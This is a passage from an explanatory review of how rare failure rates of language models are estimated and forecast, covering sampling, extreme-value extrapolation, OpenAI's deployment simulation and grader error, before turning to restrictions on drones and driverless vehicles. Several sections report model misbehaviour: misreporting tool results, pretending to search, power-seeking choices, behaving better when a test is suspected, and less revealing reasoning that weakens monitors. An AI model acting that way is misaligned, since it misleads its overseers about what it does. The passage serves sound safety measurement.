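Yang and colleagues tested their version on much rarer events. They trained the proposal's weights and counted the computation used for training in the comparison. Their version was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for one family of events, which concern whether particular tokens appear in the answer and have probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. On the small model GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the reference value in 95% of repeated runs, averaged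 over events rarer than 10⁻⁷. That error would be large for a common event, but the estimates are still useful here because 128 plain samples would almost certainly contain no such event.

All these estimates depend on how accurately harmful answers are identified, which in most of the work on harmful answers is done by another language model. If that model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the probability of a flagged answer is about 10⁻⁴ even if the true rate of harm is 10⁻⁶. Better sampling makes the estimate of the flagged rate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

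### Multilevel splitting

Splitting divides one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It requires a score $s$ that rises as the harm gets closer, and thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which marks the harm itself:

$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1) \prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

For example, a tester may want to know how often a query makes a model give an extremely long answer. The tester sends 1,000 random queries and keeps the 100 with the longest answers, the shortest of which sets a length threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to the kept queries to produce 1,000 new ones, rejecting any change that brings the length below the threshold. The 100 longest of the new answers set the next threshold, and the process repeats. If six rounds reach the extreme length, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from several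 thousand queries instead of 100 million. The estimate is less precise than that comparison suggests, because the queries in each round come from the few kept in the round before.

Errors in the factors multiply. If each of the six is 20% too high, the product is about three times the correct value. The method can also miss a whole group of dangerous queries if they look ordinary at the early thresholds, because it generates new queries by making small changes to those that passed. Many harms also have no useful score. For example, an AI system either deletes a company's data or doesn't, and Yang and colleagues note that there may be no natural measure of how close this kind of event came to happening.

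In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study answer length with a method that needs only queries and answers. It therefore works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. They draw the queries from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimated probabilities vary substantially when they choose a different distribution. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, and warn against reading them as the frequency of the behaviour in real use.

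Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. Text is hard to change by small amounts, so they instead change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes from the query just before choosing a token. The score is the gap between the chosen token and its strongest competitor. To keep the altered activations realistic, they first fit a probability distribution to activations from ordinary queries. The tails of the fitted distribution do not match those of the real one, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of their worst underestimates to this mismatch.

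One of Wu and Hilton's own methods also works with activations. It splits the activations from each query into a part that favours the chosen token and a remainder, then combines parts from different queries, so 1,000 queries give a million combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, which they aren't, and it overestimates the rarest probabilities.

Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu make that choice explicit in their scoring rule, which penalises an estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$ by

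$$\int_{p}^{\hat{p}} (t - p)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\, dt$$

They weight the penalties so that an error of a given factor counts about the same for a probability of 10⁻⁵ as for 10⁻⁹. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite in that case, so they adjusted the estimates using known true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

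The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily overestimates are penalised relative to underestimates. With $\alpha$ at 1.5 and $\varepsilon$ negligible, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low each receive a penalty of about 3.0. With $\alpha$ at 2, which reproduces Wu and Hilton's score, the penalty is 1.4 for the high estimate and 6.7 for the low one. The ranking of the two activation methods therefore depends on $\alpha$. At 1.5, splitting scores better on the one- and four-layer models and ties on the two-layer model, while at 2 the older method scores better because it tends to overestimate. That bias is an unreliable form of caution, since nobody knows whether the older method would also overestimate on a different model, or by how much.

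### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A developer who has tested 1,000 queries may need to know how likely the worst of 100,000 is to produce a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces such an answer, and extrapolating from the highest values. The measurement is informative even for a query that gave a harmless answer in the test, because it distinguishes a probability of 10⁻⁴ from one of 10⁻⁹.

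They convert each elicitation probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

where the logarithms are natural. The score rises with $p$ and has no upper limit, so a line extended to any score still corresponds to a probability below 1.

The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many observations. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large number of independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the tail becomes a straight line:

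$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

$S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, and $a$ is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. They argue for the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, so the straight line is an assumption to check against data.

The share of queries above the worst in $n$ is $1/n$. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore adds the same amount to the score, and so multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the line continues as follows.

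| Worst query in | $-\log p$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the highest probabilities in the test set. If the worst query in 1,000 had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for the worst in 100,000 would be 0.27%. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, it would be 6.1%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

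Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, including worst-query risk and behaviour frequency. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. The line above gives 1.7% for 100,000 queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10%, the same line gives about one query in 2.6 million.

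The third, aggregate risk, is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of $n$ queries once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

Risk accumulates over many queries as it does over any repeated use, except that each query has its own probability. If the line above holds throughout the upper tail and the remaining queries add almost nothing, the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries is about 12%. That is seven times the risk from the worst query alone, because about 100 of the queries have elicitation probabilities above 0.01%, and their risks add up. An ordinary test that drew one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have had about a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer.

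### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse, using requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. The baseline was a log-normal distribution fitted to $-\log p$ for all the test queries, so the ordinary queries determined the shape of its tail. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give the developer false confidence.

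The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than one power of ten, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by 0.68 powers of ten, compared with 0.08 for the baseline.

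For behaviour frequency, the method's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, while the baseline's was between 3.3 and 4.0. A moderate error in the height of the tail causes a very large error in the estimate of how rarely queries cross a threshold. For aggregate risk, with forecasts from 1,000 queries for up to 500,000, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude for the method and 2.5 for the baseline.

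Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful text, because calculating it takes a single pass through the model. A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so the total probability of getting one is higher. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 or more answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained key information. The forecasts were right in three cases out of four about whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

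The researchers also tested behaviour that no user had asked for. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing instructions for various jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase the model's own power. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. This behaviour is closer to unintended harm, though a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

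### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate for a single fixed query. They construct a series of models in which each step undoes more of the safety training, until the failure becomes common. Over part of this series, the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a roughly straight line. They count failures at one point on the line, calculate the slope from the token probabilities of those failures, and follow the line back:

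$$\hat{p} = p_* \, e^{-sd}$$

Here $p_*$ is the failure rate at the measured point, $s$ is the slope there, and $d$ is the number of steps back to the model of interest. In their example of code that compares secrets, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at a point 5.5 steps from the retrained model. With an invented slope of 1.8 per step, the estimate would be 6 × 10⁻⁶. A slope 10% higher or lower would change that estimate by a factor of 2.7.

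In their experiments, 37 of 41 such estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts, the lowest of which were a few failures in 100,000 answers. Extrapolation has an advantage over importance sampling when the proposal misses some forms of failure. In the three cases of poor coverage described earlier, its estimates were 1.3, 0.86 and 0.12 times the direct count. With good coverage, importance sampling was usually more accurate, and in one such case the extrapolation was five times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore calculate both from the same answers and use the importance-sampling estimate as a cross-check.

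### How far down anyone has checked

A method that can produce estimates as low as 10⁻⁹ may not be accurate at that level. The table gives the lowest probabilities at which four of the 2026 papers compared their estimates with independent reference values.

| Paper | Source of chance | Lowest probability checked | What the estimates were for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parulekar and Liu | Queries | About 10⁻⁹ | One particular next token, in models of one to four layers |
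| Yang and colleagues | Answers | About 10⁻⁹ | Events with reliable reference values, in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Answers | About 10⁻⁵ | Insecure code from Qwen3-8B |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | About 10⁻⁴ | Harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, in open models |

The checks reach 10⁻⁹ only for tiny models or for events that Yang and colleagues chose because they could obtain reference values. For answers that could hurt somebody, the checks stop at around 10⁻⁵. A developer who wants to use these methods to show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice less than once in 100 million interactions would need estimates at least 1,000 times below that 10⁻⁵ limit. Angell and colleagues also tested only single questions and models that do not reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to a system that works through a long task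 with tools.

Jones and colleagues face a similar limit in numbers of queries. Their largest comparisons cover at most a thousandfold increase, because measuring the true values for billions of queries would be impractical. They think the line should extend further. The table of worst queries shows why this is a large assumption, since a test of 1,000 queries cannot reveal a bend that begins at the worst query in a million.

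### When real queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so their forecasts account for a larger number of queries but not for distribution shift.

Angell and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. In many cases, the rewording changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the original wording and 1.4 × 10⁻³ for the worst of the 25 rewrites. A forecast could therefore be badly wrong if the test set covers the right subjects but words its requests differently from real users.

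They then used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

The forecasts matched the results well, but the test was easy. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests to making the forecast and 70% to checking it. Nearly every request in the second group would therefore have had other versions of itself in the first, and the second group was only a little more than twice as large.

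In the worked example, suppose that after release one query in 1,000 comes from a use the developer never tested, and that these queries have an average elicitation probability of 1%. They add 10⁻⁵ to the probability of harm per query, which was about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ before. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 100,000 queries rises from 12% to about 68%. No amount of extra testing on the old kind of query would have revealed this increase.

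Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or from a small trial release and updating the forecast as new queries come in. That makes the test set more realistic, but users may change what they ask once a new model can do more.

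## Predicting failure rates by replaying real use

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use, which requires a large record of real conversations. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has such a record and uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with what happened.

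### How a replay works

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in service. They delete everything after each chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list. For each behaviour on the list, the researchers write a fixed prompt that another language model, the grader, uses to label every reply. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the flagged share with the forecast.

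In the weighted sum over queries, $P(x)$ now comes from real conversations, so nobody has to invent a distribution. The replay stops after one reply, so it leaves out how the user would have responded. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours. Some, such as help with violent crime, usually begin when a user asks for something forbidden. Others are closer to unintended harm, such as inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned or reinforcing a user's delusions. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and the sample excluded the Enterprise version, conversations with attached files and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.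 A forecast from this sample is therefore of little use for predicting failures in, for example, a hospital's own assistant.

The forecasts for the three earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was in public use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

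### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows flagged replies per 100,000 for six of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
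| Inventing facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 12.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

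Assuming that the new model will behave like the old one gives a forecast with much less computation. On the published figures, reusing GPT-5.2's rates for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of a factor of about 1.5, and the worst error is a factor of about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this baseline, but their test did not support that (p = 0.66). The result had looked better for the simulation before they corrected a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

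The simulation was more accurate than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most for a release decision. But selecting this group favours the simulation, because the old rates are wrong by at least that factor for every behaviour in it, and nobody can know before a release which behaviours it will include.

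The simulation was better than OpenAI's usual pre-release test at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. The usual test consists of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%), pooled over three changes of model. The two methods differed in five cases, and three of those concern extremism, where the usual test found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10. The extremism cases do count against the usual test, because a test that never finds a failure is poor at predicting changes in a rate, but the comparison is based on very few cases. Across all the tracked behaviours, including those the usual test does not cover, the simulation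 predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time when a rate changed this much.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the rate later seen in use, but only three or four at the forecast rate, so chance cannot explain the difference. Williams and colleagues then replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that the users' messages matched real use and any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without that error the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the live service, and they have since changed the software.

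### Harms below the detection floor

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases, and by the rule of three an empty sample rules out only rates above about one in 67,000. Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count so that no forecast is zero. A behaviour that never appears in 200,000 replies therefore gets a forecast of one in 400,000 solely because of this convention.

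The floor is higher for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would always notice a new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the GPT-5.4 sample of about 700,000 conversations. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours and capped the chance of missing any of them at 5%. On those assumptions, the audit can rule out new behaviours more common than about one in 35,000. The only evidence that the audit notices new behaviours is that it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was fairly common.

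A behaviour just below the one-in-200,000 floor could occur almost 500 times a year in a service that handles 100 million messages a year. The floor is 500 times too high for the chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in 100 million interactions. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to the choice of conversations.

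Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, already does this to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company picks items with a probability that depends on their number of views and on a risk score from another model, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven selection. As with any importance sampling, the sample will probably miss an unforeseen danger if its risk score is low. Oversampling also can't find failures that depend on a new ability of the model if no old conversation calls for that ability.

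### Errors by the grader

A grader can miss real cases and flag harmless replies. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of a behaviour, $r$ the share of real cases that the grader catches and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags. Dobi and colleagues give the measured rate as

$$m = r\theta + f(1 - \theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives a standard correction:

$$\theta = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

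When a behaviour is rare, $f$ matters far more than $r$. A grader that catches only 90% of cases lowers the estimate by 10%, but if the true rate is 0.1%, an $f$ of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on how common the measured outcome is. In its example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%.

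The rates in OpenAI's study are low enough for this to matter. The grader flagged 5.2 replies per 100,000 for reinforcing delusions. Suppose, with invented figures, that it catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 3 harmless replies in 100,000. The true rate would then be about 2.4 per 100,000, less than half the measured rate. To show with 95% confidence that $f$ is below 3 in 100,000, people would have to check about 100,000 harmless replies and find none flagged.

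Missed cases become the bigger problem when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that judged AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how often it raises false alarms. It flagged none of the conversations in one set, so the correction formula couldn't estimate a failure rate for them. Human checks on a separate sample can still help set an upper bound. If they show that the judge catches a fifth of failures, the rule-of-three bound becomes five times as high.

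Comparing forecasts with later use does not reveal these errors, because the same grader measures both. If the grader misses four-fifths of invented facts before and after release, the forecast of the flagged rate can be accurate while the true rate is five times the flagged rate. False alarms can also make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose the true rate is 1 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 in use, and the grader adds 20 false alarms per 100,000 to each. The measured rates are then 21 and 30, so the forecast appears too low by a factor of about 1.4 when it is too low by a factor of 10.

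Some of the definitions also depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. A statement counts as an invented fact only if the model presents it as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise, so a wrong drug dose would not count if nothing in the reasoning indicated that it was wrong. The graders may also miss more failures if newer models include less evidence of them in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

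### Old conversations and new users

The forecasts assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. This held fairly well for GPT-5.4, where the change in users' messages alone made forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. That evidence covers two weeks of use, beginning a week after release, and a model that closely resembled its predecessor. Williams and colleagues warn against extending it to a model with substantially new abilities. They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of that. Conversations from the last few weeks before a release may therefore give better forecasts than a sample from several months.

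Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested much older conversations. They took about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors let their chats be published in exchange for free use of earlier OpenAI models. They had five newer models write new final replies, then compared how often 19 behaviours were flagged in those replies and in private ChatGPT data. In 95% of cases, the WildChat estimate was within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested both ways, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

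An outside researcher could therefore learn which ordinary failures of a chatbot are common and which are rare. WildChat was less useful for comparing models, since it identified the better of two in 64% of comparisons, and guessing would get 50%. It was also much worse for six behaviours involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. The average error across all eight behaviours in the misalignment group, which includes these six, was only 3.6, so a few extreme cases probably account for most of the 37-fold difference. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader, as outsiders would have to do, raised that average to 4.0. With 100,000 conversations, an outsider also has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once only if it occurs in about three or more of every 100,000 replies.

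Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors only because they had the private data. An outsider who applies WildChat to another company's model can't tell how far off the resulting estimate is. Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies. Their ranking of 11 of these closely matched one from Petri, a tool from the rival developer Anthropic that tests models in artificial scenarios. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour its own family. Repeating the ranking with a different judge gave nearly the same order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. As of October 2026, the published checks of replay forecasts against real use appear to be OpenAI's own.

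### Simulated tools

A model that edits files or sends messages can't safely repeat those actions on live systems during a test. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

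They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. Without the extra information, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of it, GPT-5.4 did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the simulation has no obvious flaws, but GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools and may not notice its own mistakes. A more direct check is to compare how often a model misbehaves in each setting. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's rates in simulated and real Codex use agreed just about within the margin of error. The original conversation helps less when the new model takes a different course, which is also when a new kind of damage is most likely.

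### When the model suspects a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the forecast failure rate will be too low. OpenAI researchers say that such suspicion has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured this suspicion in GPT-5.2 by comparing replays of its own conversations with real use and with tests designed by researchers.

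| Measure | Real use | Replay | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| The model reasons about how others grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

On all three measures, the replay is far closer to real use than the purpose-built tests. A suspicion rate of 5% does not itself bias the forecast, because the model suspects a test about as often in real use. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that contained its own earlier replies. A new model has to continue from an older model's replies, and a mismatch in style might make it suspicious. The two lower measures also count only suspicions the model puts into words.

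A model's average rate of suspicion can hide much higher suspicion in the conversations that matter most for rare harm. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked whether the situations that prompt suspicion overlap with those that matter for safety. According to the reply, tool errors and unexpected changes to files are one trigger, in both real and simulated use. Suppose a model would delete a user's files in one task out of 10,000, always after a tool error. Suppose also that flaws in the simulated error make it suspicious in 90% of those tasks, and that it behaves well whenever it is suspicious. The forecast would then be one in 100,000, which is ten times too low, even though the model's overall rate of suspicion would have risen by less than 0.01 percentage points.

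OpenAI has since compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The drop may reflect better behaviour, as OpenAI believes, but Astra's reasoning is also less revealing. If the graders relied on that reasoning and caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's (invented figures), the number of flags would halve with no change in behaviour.

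## How restrictions on use enter the calculation

Every failure rate depends on how people use the system, and the operator controls part of that use. A restriction can reduce the number of demands, the probability of failure on each demand, or the harm a failure causes. An analyst has to determine which of these a restriction changes before counting it as a reduction in risk, because some restrictions improve one and worsen another.

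Suppose a company flies survey drones for 10,000 hours a year. They crash once in 1,000 hours, and one crash in 100 injures somebody (all three figures are invented). The company should expect 0.1 injuries a year. Flying half as many hours would halve that. A ban on flying in strong wind would also halve it if the ban halved the crash rate, as would a rule to keep away from footpaths if the rule halved the share of crashes that injure somebody. Together the three restrictions would cut the expected injuries to an eighth, or 0.0125 a year.

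A rule to fly only at night is harder to judge. If a quarter as many people are outdoors then, a crash is a quarter as likely to injure somebody. But if darkness also makes crashes four times as common, the probability of injury per flight stays the same. An analyst who adjusted for the number of people outdoors but kept the daytime crash rate would wrongly report a fourfold reduction in risk.

### Inside and outside the limits

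A restriction helps only while the system stays within it. The full probability of harm has a term for each case:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{inside}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{inside}) + P(\text{outside}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{outside})$$

Many analysts calculate only the harm within the limits, and so assume, without saying so, that $P(\text{outside})$ is zero. A driverless shuttle, for example, might injure someone once in 10 million kilometres within its limits but once in 10,000 kilometres outside them, such as in fog it was never tested in.

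| Share of driving outside the limits | Injuries per km | Compared with the inside-only figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 times |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 times |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 times |

If the shuttle spends 1% of its driving outside the limits, making it ten times safer inside them lowers the total harm rate by only about 8%. The developer would reduce harm more by keeping the shuttle inside the limits. The harm rate outside the limits is also the hardest figure in the formula to estimate, because developers do most of their testing inside them.

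*Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations in Mobility as a Service* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) describes how a driverless taxi can leave its operational design domain. The taxi may misjudge the objects and events around it, a critical part may fail, or the weather may get worse during the trip. It should then fall back to a "minimal risk condition", which keeps the passengers and other road users safe. In the fleet the paper describes, remote staff can order this fallback or suggest a route, but they can't drive the car.

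The probability that a taxi keeps driving outside its limits is the probability that it leaves them multiplied by the probability that the fallback then fails. If it leaves them on one trip in 1,000 and the fallback fails one time in 100, this happens on one trip in 100,000. However, the fallback relies on the taxi's own diagnostics to detect that it has left its limits. If a dirty camera both takes the taxi outside its limits and keeps the diagnostics from detecting this (a common-cause failure), the fallback might fail one time in five, which raises the figure to one trip in 5,000.

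Fleet operators can also set tighter limits than the developer did. Correa-Jullian and colleagues mention connectivity and communication with passengers as reasons, but tighter limits also leave a safety margin. If the developer tested the taxi in heavy rain and the operator calls it back in moderate rain, a taxi that stays out too long is still in conditions the developer tested.

### An error rate belongs to a domain

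Restrictions on use can change a system's error rate without changing the system. Hans-Werner Wiesbrock gives an example in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on random photographs of cats and dogs taken there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by the true proportions.

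An operator who accepts only photographs of cats would cut the error rate from 9.3% to 5% with the same classifier. If customers ignored the rule and one photograph in ten showed a dog, the error rate would be 6%.

An operational design domain normally lists the permitted conditions but not how common each one is, so it isn't enough to calculate an error rate. Wiesbrock adds these probabilities to an ontology, a structured catalogue of everything that can occur in the domain, and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology. For a railway, the catalogue covers types of line, curves, signals, weather, and the people and vehicles near the track.

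The modeller divides measurements such as distance into ranges, so that every possible situation falls into exactly one class, and gives each class a probability. If three in seven animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class of black dogs has a probability of one in seven. Testers draw cases at random according to these probabilities. Combinatorial testing, the common alternative, uses about the same number of cases for each combination of properties, so its raw pass rate is a poor measure of performance in use.

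A real railway has too many classes for anyone to assign each probability by hand. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller supplies only the frequency of each property on its own and a description of how the properties depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

Dependencies between conditions can greatly affect the estimate. Suppose there is fog in 10% of operating hours and darkness in 40%. The two could coincide in anywhere from 0% to 10% of hours. Treating them as independent gives 4%. If a detector misses people mainly in fog at night, and fog on that line forms only at night, assuming independence understates the miss rate by a factor of 2.5.

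Ideally the modeller keeps dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail in every situation within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically, and argues that a rough model is still better than none. This argument is convincing for an accuracy of 90%, but less so for the railway detector, which may miss only one person in a million. If the model omits a kind of situation that makes up one encounter in 100,000, and the detector misses half the people in it, those misses alone come to five in a million.

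A model of this kind makes restrictions easier to assess. To find the harm rate inside the new limits, the analyst sets the probability of each forbidden class to zero, rescales the others and reweights the existing test results. Popov's weighted sum allows this to be done for driving conditions. The model describes only the domain, so it does not help estimate the probability of leaving it.

### Drones and the people below them

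For drones, regulators have a formal procedure for handling the trade-off between restrictions and reliability, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It applies to flights that go beyond the general rules for low-risk drones but don't need the kind of certification an airliner does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in September 2025, in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). A June 2026 revision of EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes that version as the latest. Version 2.0 remained valid alongside it, and Finland's regulator, Traficom, was accepting applications under both in January 2026, according to its *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026).

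SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, counting only people who have no part in the operation. Its targets for collisions with crewed aircraft are one per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mainly responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and one per billion where air traffic control is responsible.

The reasoning for people on the ground is the product formula run backwards. In a simplified version,

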